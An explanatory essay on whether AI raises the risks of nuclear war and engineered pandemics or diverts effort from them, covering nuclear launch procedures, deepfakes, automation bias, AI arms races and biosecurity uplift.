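# Whether AI risk compounds nuclear and biological catastrophe risks or diverts attention from them

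## The two claims and how they fit together

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as preventing nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. In the release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, noted that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and called for "the same level of effort" on AI. The Center wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aimed to make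 this easier with a short text signed by many experts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the signatures as a reason to take the warnings seriously.

The sentence lists three dangers together but leaves open how they affect one another. AI might make nuclear war and biological catastrophe more likely, mainly by degrading the information and judgement on which decisions rest. Separately, concern about AI might either draw attention, money and policy effort away from the older threats or bring more to them. Critics took up this question of priorities at once. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied on the day of publication that the people who control a technology have usually been a greater danger than the technology itself. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of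 AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and migration crises.

A *risk factor* makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without directly causing the harm. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and gives the example of a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could push the countries fighting it towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Ord also counts anything that weakens people's ability to respond to a catastrophe as a risk factor.

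*Compounding* means that AI raises the probability or severity of nuclear war or biological catastrophe. AI does not have to be very capable to do this. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that the systems of that time could already act as risk factors.

*Diversion*, or crowding out, means that AI receives attention, money or policy effort that would otherwise have gone to nuclear or biological threats. This is hard to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the work on AI. If a foundation opens an AI programme with new money while its nuclear programme shrinks for unrelated reasons, it has not diverted anything. *Complementarity* is the opposite effect, in which effort on AI increases effort on nuclear or biological threats, as when legislators who worry about AI-designed pathogens tighten the checks on DNA orders.

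The compounding claim is about AI's effect on nuclear and biological risks, and the diversion claim is about how people divide limited effort. Either can be true without the other. AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous without taking funding or attention from arms control, and concern about AI could draw specialists away from arms control even if AI itself did not change the nuclear danger. Some people make both claims. Richards and colleagues warn that flawed AI in an autonomous nuclear strike system could have drastic consequences, and they also think that a campaign about rogue superintelligence would distract from nuclear war. Proof of compounding would not answer their complaint about distraction and would, if anything, strengthen it.

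The two claims can share a cause, though. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a possible "AI cold war" between states that would raise the chance of armed conflict and also pull resources away from other pressing problems. In that case, the diversion would come mostly from rivalry over AI rather than from worry about AI safety.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the effects combine. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and AI raises it by 30%. Because effort is diverted to AI, diplomacy is neglected and expertise goes unfunded, which raises the new figure by another 10%. Safeguards that governments adopt because of AI then reduce the result by 10%. The last column assumes that each annual chance stays constant for 50 years.

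| Assumption | Annual chance | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 1% | 39.5% |
| AI raises the danger by 30% | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| Diversion adds a further 10% | 1.43% | 51.3% |
| Safeguards remove a tenth | about 1.29% | 47.7% |

Diversion does more harm if AI also compounds nuclear and biological risks. If AI raises a 1% risk of catastrophe to 1.3%, neglect that increases the risk by a tenth adds 0.13 percentage points rather than 0.1, which is 30% more. This assumes that neglect raises the risk in proportion. If it added a fixed amount whatever AI did, the two effects would simply sum. Safeguards that removed a tenth of the risk would nearly cancel the effect of neglect, and almost all of the remaining increase would come from compounding. To bring the risk back to 1%, safeguards would have to remove about 30% of it.

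Nobody knows any of these inputs, including the 1%, with useful precision. But the arithmetic shows that a person can consistently believe in all three effects, and that whether the net result is positive or negative depends on their sizes.

### How a nuclear launch decision is made

Whether AI compounds nuclear danger depends on where it enters the sequence of events that leads to a launch. The American sequence is the best documented. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president works through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, procedures and links used to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit orders. The Congressional Research Service's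 *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and ground radars track incoming missiles. A warning centre then assesses whether an attack is under way, using two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one should not produce a false alarm in both. If the assessment points to an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who describe the threat and the options. The president may then choose a prepared plan from the briefcase that a military aide always carries, confirm his identity with personal codes, and send the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which carries it out. The commanders can advise the president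 but cannot veto the order, although the Congressional Research Service notes that doubts about its legality would probably lead to consultation and changes.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after subtracting the time for mechanical steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide how to respond.

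The president has to decide within those minutes only if he wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. He can wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on that option. Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Some point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, any of which could have started a global war if a president had acted on it. Others reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack.

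American policy on AI in nuclear decisions concentrates on the final step. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 Congress added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Human control of launch, the principle that only people may authorise and carry out the use of nuclear weapons, therefore has official backing. The principle still allows AI in the earlier steps. General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Software that sorts information or suggests options while a person decides is called decision support, and the compounding argument is largely about how it affects that person.

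AI could also make it harder for leaders to wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the prospect that AI-based intelligence work will locate submarines and missiles that countries now hide. A president who doubted that his forces would survive an attack would have much more reason to hurry. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, expects AI in early-warning systems to cause more false alarms and fears that faster operations will press leaders into authorising a response before they understand the situation.

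A nuclear crisis could grow out of a conventional war, rather than begin with a missile on a radar screen, and last for days. Leaders would then depend on the wider *information environment*, meaning all the reports, images, intelligence and public claims that reach decision-makers and citizens. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) describes how nuclear brinkmanship and disinformation campaigns accompanied the 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It does not attribute the disinformation to AI. But rules about who may launch nuclear weapons do little to protect leaders from false information during a crisis of several days.

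### What stands between an intention and a biological attack

Practical obstacles, rather than anything like the president's nuclear codes, protect people from biological weapons. An attacker must choose a suitable agent, learn how to work with it, and obtain it from nature, from a laboratory or by building it from ordered DNA. If he orders DNA, he may face *synthesis screening*, in which suppliers check who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. He must then grow the agent and keep it potent, which takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions, and release it in a way that infects people. Disease surveillance, treatment and vaccines may still limit the harm. States can hire the necessary staff, but a lone attacker has to get past every obstacle himself, so the hardest one limits what he can do.

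*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might lower these obstacles. It could help to design pathogens that are deadlier or harder to treat than natural ones, and it could give many more people access to expert knowledge, possibly as step-by-step instructions, at a time when gene synthesis is getting cheaper. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents. However, these were computer designs for chemical rather than biological agents, and someone would still have had to make them. The useful measure for the biological case is *uplift*, which is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as web search. Large uplift in choosing an agent matters less if the person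 still can't grow it.

The far end of the series can weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. *The biosecurity outlook* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes AI design tools with few safeguards alongside deep cuts to American public health research, disease monitoring and stockpiles, and a year without meaningful steps to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. The cuts make any epidemic worse, and so make uplift more dangerous where it exists, but they are not compounding because AI did not cause them. They would count as diversion only if AI had absorbed the money, and the Bulletin instead blames the change of government in January 2025 and a political backlash after COVID-19.

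### The Doomsday Clock in 2026

Since 1947, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used its Doomsday Clock to express how close humanity is to destroying itself. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), dated 27 January, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board set the clock closer to midnight than ever before. The board cited AI along with three conflicts involving nuclear powers, an arms race, the approaching end of the New START treaty, climate change and biological threats. The treaty expired in February, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) confirms.

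The board holds that AI compounds nuclear and biological risks. It objects to how the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, and it warns that AI could help design pathogens against which people have no effective defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) adds that relying heavily on "black-box" systems, whose reasoning users cannot inspect, could be a serious danger in nuclear decisions even if a human always makes the final decision. The board asks the three countries to hold talks on guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command.

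The board also writes that AI-driven distortion of public information will probably remain an obstacle to dealing with nuclear war and pandemics. People would then do less about these older threats because AI had corrupted the discussion, not because worry about AI had replaced worry about them. This is compounding rather than diversion under Ord's definition, which includes a weakened ability to respond.

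The Clock is set by a committee's judgement, and no scale converts its seconds into probabilities. Because the board weighs everything together, the setting does not show how much of the danger the board attributes to AI. It is good evidence of what a group of specialists in nuclear risk, climate and technology believes, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

### Attention, money and policy effort

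Concern about AI risk can divert several limited resources. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, funders must choose what to support, and public attention is finite. Three of these need separate treatment because they behave differently.

Attention is the easiest resource to shift, but shifts in it are the hardest to interpret. Researchers track it through surveys and news coverage, often to test the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis, which holds that people can sustain only a limited amount of concern, so a new worry displaces old ones. Space on a newspaper's front page is fixed, but a reader who becomes frightened of AI may also become more frightened of nuclear war.

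Spending categories are a misleading guide to whether AI diverts money from work on nuclear and biological risks. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from 2025 to 2034. That is nuclear spending, and reliable warning systems may well reduce the danger, but the figure is almost no help in judging whether arms-control researchers can pay their staff. In biology, the categories overlap. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts malicious use first among its four categories of AI danger, and biological weapons are a leading case of it. A grant for keeping AI models from helping would-be bioterrorists is therefore both AI and biosecurity funding, and counting it only as AI funding would suggest a diversion that may not exist.

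Policy effort means hearings, laws, negotiating rounds and the working hours of officials. It can grow in one area without shrinking in another, unless there is a hard limit, such as a summit with room for only one agreement. It can also move in the opposite direction from the other two: a government might pass a law on DNA suppliers in a year when newspapers ignored pandemics and foundations cut their grants.

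For all three, a rise in AI activity alongside a fall in nuclear or biological activity proves little. Swoboda and colleagues examined the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. For each alleged effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from the neglected problem. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was responsible, and the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both current and future problems.

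## The view that AI makes nuclear and biological catastrophe more likely

Most people who hold this view expect people to face the same decisions as before with worse information, less time and more reason to be afraid. They do not expect a machine to start a war on its own. In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, the research group Rethink Priorities describes several ways AI built for limited tasks could lead to nuclear war. In one, a brittle system launches weapons when nobody wants it to. In another, leaders launch because they have incomplete information. In a third, an incident with autonomous conventional weapons escalates, or such weapons leave a country so outmatched that it turns to its nuclear ones.

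Each route depends on every step in a chain happening. An opponent needs to break only one step, so it matters a good deal which is the weakest.

### False reports, and too many true ones

Herbert Lin, a security analyst at Stanford and a former member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, has developed the argument about information at length. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in March 2026, Lin uses "corruption" of information to cover lies, provocative posts, true statements that mislead, and material that merely distracts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce such material in enormous volumes, increasingly as images and video. They also take little skill to use, so many more people can produce it.

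In a crisis, someone could release false material tailored to its audience. Analysts would spend scarce time sorting through it, and Lin fears that some of it could shape the early assessments and briefings that leaders receive. A leader could then misjudge what the opponent is doing and escalate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that the volume of false material could overwhelm any timely effort to establish what is real. If so, the material could do harm even if no single fake were convincing.

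Part of this argument predates the chatbots. In a chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, Slovic and Lin (2020) wrote that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. They argued that social media encourages such reactions because it spreads information faster, removes journalists' fact-checking and changes how leaders deal with one another and with their own publics.

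In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Erin Dumbacher imagines a fake that convinces the leader of a nuclear state that an opponent is about to strike first. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fabricated video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023, another persuaded people that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a general mobilisation. President Trump already sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also mentions American and Pakistani leaders reacting to AI-generated images and sharing them.

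This argument is weakest where it assumes that a launch decision would depend on a circulating fake. A fake video can't create a radar track, and it also has to survive checks by officials who have better sources than the public. But sensors don't help much in judging intentions, such as whether a strike was deliberate or a mobilisation is a bluff, and these judgements matter most when a conventional war is escalating. Even a fake that fools nobody in the command centre may enrage voters and make it harder for a leader to back down.

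Deepfakes can also increase the danger by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe as the "liar's dividend". In a crisis, a government might dismiss a genuine recording that proved a strike was an accident. But a leader who trusts nothing may decide to wait, in which case bad information lowers the danger. Lin's chain depends on confusion pushing leaders towards action more often than towards delay, and nobody has measured which happens more.

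### Judgement under the influence of software

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin believe that the danger would remain even if every report reaching the leader were accurate. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes an imaginary exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but the crisis gets worse because an uncertain and worried official reads the movement as possible preparation.

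Their argument relies mostly on two habits of mind. One is *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims, so they register a million deaths as a figure. The other is *prominence*, the tendency to focus on one urgent goal, such as saving troops or ending a war, and neglect everything else. Nuclear war's later effects, such as ruined harvests and collapsed health services, are hard to picture and get neglected. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, a summary of the 2020 chapter, suggests that prominence probably influenced the Truman administration's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

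Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a major city that would end the war sooner with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was only slightly lower among those told it would kill 2 million civilians (27.6%) than among those told it would kill 100,000 (31.6%).

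The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% of participants now chose one of the two, mostly the smaller. 100,000 deaths looked moderate next to 2 million. So the options people are shown can change whether they choose a nuclear strike at all, even when every number is correct.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative, human-centred solutions. Kimball also worries about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* links this bias to accidents,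 misjudgements and unintended escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* extends the concern to every stage of nuclear command, where AI may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of the situation.

The classic example of a person overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported an American attack. He correctly judged the alarm false. The fear is that fewer people will overrule a machine that is usually reliable and gives fluent explanations. Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* recounts a case from spring 2026 in which a chatbot's error about a Chinese ship's cargo led armed Americans to prepare to board it.

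Crises also differ from peacetime, so such a system can be right every day for ten years without having encountered anything like a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies this difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

The weakest step in this argument is the move from evidence about human judgment to a claim about AI. The survey asked ordinary citizens a hypothetical question, no AI took part, and the people who compared the two strikes had already answered once. The experiment shows that the menu of options affects people's choices, but the president's military aide already carries a menu written by human planners. Slovic and Lin also object to a Pentagon review that aims to give the president more nuclear options, which would be a problem without any software. For AI to add to the risk,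 it has to produce worse menus than planners do or make leaders question them less. An algorithm could also add options short of nuclear use that tired staff had missed.

The chain also depends on leaders consulting the software. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* treats this as highly likely when national leaders make nuclear decisions. In a Futurism report, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as the federation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command. AI Frontiers disagrees about the leaders, arguing that politicians trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine against it.

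### Less time to decide

The commentary in AI Frontiers focuses more on speed, and its main example is the boost-glide weapon. A rocket carries the weapon up, and it then glides towards its target and can change course on the way. Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle are of this type. AI-enabled control and navigation let them steer around sensors and defences, so defenders detect them later, even though they don't fly much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. According to the commentary, defenders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, but would have under ten with a hypersonic weapon.

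Leaders tend to make worse decisions when they have less time because they fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them.

Faster fighting with conventional weapons could have a similar effect. Kimball fears that autonomous weapons using AI-generated targeting plans will strike sites linked to an opponent's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball writes that India launched an attack of this kind on Pakistan in 2025. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a nuclear response is far from automatic.

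Time pressure also makes automation bias more likely, just when there is least time to catch an error. Tong Zhao of Princeton, whom Jacobs quotes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, does not expect any country to give a machine control of its nuclear arsenal soon, but thinks extremely short timelines would give military planners a stronger incentive to rely on AI.

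In the argument about missiles, AI's contribution to the danger is doubtful. A glide weapon that can evade radar shortens the time leaders have to decide, whatever software steers it. Infrared satellites can still detect its rocket, so the first warning arrives on time and only the radar confirmation is late. Having less time matters mainly to a leader who thinks that waiting means losing the ability to retaliate.

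### Rivalry and the fear of being disarmed

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that enough of a country's weapons will survive an attack for it to retaliate. AI can weaken that expectation even if the weapons are no less likely to survive, because a leader who wrongly believes the country's submarines are exposed will act as hastily as one who is right.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in a 2018 article for the World Economic Forum that a system able to combine drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an opponent's weapons might convince the opponent that it could lose its ability to strike back. The opponent would then rush to restore the balance by any means available. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology in crises, argues that gathering such information could itself be a provocation, because the new systems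 can penetrate an opponent's territory and networks.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the argument furthest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add the prospect of a missile defence with no gaps to the fear that AI will find hidden submarines and launchers. A country that expects either may automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Weaker states that are losing ground would have the most reason to do so. Cyberattacks add another risk, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

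Countries fear permanent inferiority as well as being disarmed. As AI Frontiers recounts, Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912, about 59% as many, yet fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in the First World War. China has deterred the United States with some 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16%. Policymakers, however, seem to equate second place in AI with total loss. If AI speeds up the making of better AI, a lead might grow, and a country that fell behind might never catch up.

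It is also hard to know who is ahead. Governments can count ships and warheads, but they can only guess how a model's test scores would translate into success in battle. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and according to AI Frontiers, these errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues conclude that two countries might go to war with each expecting to win.

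#### Why race at all?

In the extreme case, one country starts a preventive war to stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this incentive in *Against racing to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If AGI would let its owner dominate the world, rivals have reason to fight before anyone gets it, especially because the leader can't credibly promise not to use it against them.

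Advocates of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The first two columns of scores below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of that reasoning, and they intend the numbers only as a ranking. Higher scores are better for country A. The last column is an invented extension, which assumes that A's own racing adds dangers that lower A's score by 1.5 points.

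| | A holds back | A races | A races, with added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| B holds back | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B races | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Without the added danger, A does better by racing whatever B does. The danger means that A should race only if B does, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

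Rendall and colleagues themselves raise several doubts about this chain. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Spies might quickly erase any lead. Leaders may dismiss the prospect as science fiction. It is also hard to picture the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computer research.

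The last of these is the strongest, and it makes preventive war the weakest step in the argument. A milder version of the argument doesn't need that step, because fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis that began over something else. The obvious place for such a crisis is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. There is also less reason now to hope that leaders will not take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

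### Disease, and arguments about disease

In the best-known biological scenario, AI widens access to dangerous knowledge, and a person or group that wants to use it engineers a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called this scenario speculative in 2022, but thought AI's success in predicting protein shapes made it worth taking seriously.

The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's article *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea* describes a fictional case that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has since presented at the Munich Security Conference. A dissident group hides behind a new company that holds every permit needed to order synthetic genetic material, and uses AI to make a respiratory virus more dangerous. By the time a vaccine arrives, a little over a year after the first outbreak, more than 850 million people have caught the disease and 60 million have died. The organisers deliberately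 left out how the group would spread the virus. The researchers judged the threat realistic, given present and near-future capabilities.

The group in the story has qualified microbiologists and virologists, whom real attackers usually lack, and AI saves them years of trial and error. A lone attacker would struggle most with the practical work, and the uplift trials test how much AI helps with that. The vaccine in the story also comes from AI, so even this account has AI helping with defence as well as attack.

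A second biological chain does not require an engineered pathogen. An outbreak ends quickly only if people cooperate with quarantine, masks and vaccination, which they do when they trust the authorities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the waves of false claims and vaccine conspiracy theories during COVID-19, much of which spread on social media, where AI systems choose what users see. The same loss of trust would lead to more deaths in a deadlier pandemic. This chain has fewer speculative steps, but its weakness is that it is hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to AI. People spread rumours about vaccines long before software chose what they saw, and distrust of governments has many other causes.

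A third possibility is that governments will disagree about whether an outbreak was an attack. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence spread the false story that the United States had created HIV, but had to plant it in newspapers and wait for it to spread. Language models and image generators would make such a campaign quick and cheap. Wider access to biological know-how would also make an accusation easier to believe, since more states and groups could plausibly have carried out an attack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that rivalry could push states to develop biological weapons. They cite an annual budget of $1.4 million for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. A government that suspects an attack has few neutral authorities to turn to.

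The remaining steps are conjecture. The accused state would have to be a nuclear power or the ally of one, the accuser would have to act before scientists had studied the pathogen, and other governments would have to fail to restrain the accuser. Each step is possible, but this chain has more unsupported steps than any of the others.

### Where the chains meet

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their version of the argument as a diagram, with AI on the left, its social effects in the middle and the sources of existential risk on the right. Some of its arrows relate to nuclear and biological danger.

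| From | Through | To |
|---|---|---|
| AI | deliberate misuse | biological risk; social media |
| Social media | changes in how people act together | biological and environmental risk; weaker political decisions |
| Relations between states | war between great powers | nuclear and biological risk |
| Relations between states | an AI arms race | loss of control over advanced AI; resources diverted from other risks |

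Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively judge that rivalry between states affects five of their six sources of risk, more than any other factor, which makes it a priority for research. They call any comparison of magnitude based on their diagram speculative, however. In the diagram, cyberattacks contribute to catastrophe only by worsening relations between states.

The diagram also has no direct arrow from social media to nuclear risk, so it shows false information raising that risk only by weakening politics in general. Lin later described a more direct route, in which a fake gets into a crisis briefing. The diagram doesn't show automation bias or the shrinking decision window separately. Both would sit between rivalry and nuclear war, and they would reinforce each other. Rivals adopt faster weapons, which leave less time to decide, and people with less time rely more on software.

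People who hold this view worry about AI's effects even when each one looks modest, because the effects can multiply. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a false alarm arises, a leader believes it, and the leader acts before anyone corrects it. If AI makes each of these three steps 1.3 times as likely, the whole chain becomes about 2.2 times as likely (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). A safeguard that halved the chance of any one step would bring the total back to about 1.1 times the original, which is why people who hold this view also have some hope for partial safeguards.

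### What kind of AI is the danger?

People who hold this view disagree sharply about superintelligence. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that people in the industry believed self-improving AI could kill everyone within the decade. Slovic and Lin, writing just afterward, respond that ordinary human fallibility, amplified by today's machines, may be enough to cause catastrophe. Thorne thinks the fear of a hostile superintelligence deserves attention but depends on a series of large, unproven steps. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence has always relied on a false belief in rational leaders, and that AI often magnifies the biases deterrence theory leaves out because people build it from human material.

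Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see the race towards superintelligence as the main driver of the danger. They worry about a rival winning, about war, and about humanity losing control of the superintelligence, and they consider any analysis that omits loss of control drastically incomplete. They attribute much of the nuclear danger to what governments expect AI to become.

Kimball stands between the two camps, arguing that governments can no longer deal with AI and nuclear weapons separately, that present tools are already dangerous in nuclear operations, and that self-improving systems will make matters worse. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports a similar view among Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026. They warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control, and urged governments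 to halt both arms races.

If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the danger Slovic and Lin describe would hardly change, since chatbots, deepfakes and frightened leaders would still be there. But much of the danger described in the October 2026 paper would fade, because no country would have to fear that another was about to gain a permanent lead.

They recommend different remedies accordingly. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. AI Frontiers calls measures to keep AI away from launch decisions largely symbolic, and would first regulate hypersonic weapons and teach political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do. Kimball, who considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, asks nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control, build automatic "firebreaks" into command systems to block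 AI actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, report regularly on the AI tools they use, and give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. Abandoning those postures would give a leader more time to assess a false alarm, whether it came from a deepfake, an algorithm or a faulty satellite.

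## The view that AI leaves these risks unchanged or lowers them

Some specialists expect AI to make little difference to the danger of nuclear war because they think no government will let software decide on a launch. Others expect it to make warnings more reliable, treaties easier to verify and outbreaks quicker to stop. These arguments are in some tension, since the first relies on governments keeping AI out of nuclear decisions and the second relies on them using it in the systems that inform those decisions.

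### Why leaders would keep the decision for themselves

Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, begins his case in the AI Frontiers commentary with the technical obstacles. A government could trust AI with a nuclear decision only if an enemy could not steer it with manipulated data, and engineers have found that kind of robustness very hard to achieve. The system would also need examples to learn from, and there is no training data for nuclear war.

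Law is another obstacle. Congress has called for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer accepts that governments can change or ignore laws, so he relies mainly on a political argument. He argues that leaders would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons.

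Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear targeting. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them find hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. Nuclear plans, however, mostly list large targets chosen in advance, so finding them quickly matters much less.

Singer also cites a collection of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related products, none of which, he writes, sought AI for nuclear decisions. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied these requests, which the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They had no access to classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the requests were for small, experimental purchases and were aimed at companies that had not worked with the military before.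 China is very unlikely to buy nuclear command software this way, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence that it isn't seeking AI for nuclear decisions.

The requests do include software to forecast political crises from news and social media, to aid strategic decisions, and tools to detect undersea American vessels. Neither would give a machine control of a launch, but the forecasts could affect what Chinese leaders believe during a crisis, and the detection tools could affect how safe American leaders think their submarines are.

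Singer still thinks AI makes it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. His argument that leaders will keep the launch decision for themselves works best for those who expect to be alive to make it. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) considers leaders who fear being killed in a surprise attack in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Such a leader can name a clear successor or allow lower commanders to launch. The Soviet leadership, which had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough, built Perimetr, the "dead hand" system. Once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met, it could enable a launch without further action by the leadership. Long thinks a similar ruler today might want an AI imitation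 of his own judgement to succeed him. The refusal to share power that Singer expects to keep machines out of the launch decision could therefore also lead a ruler to give it to one.

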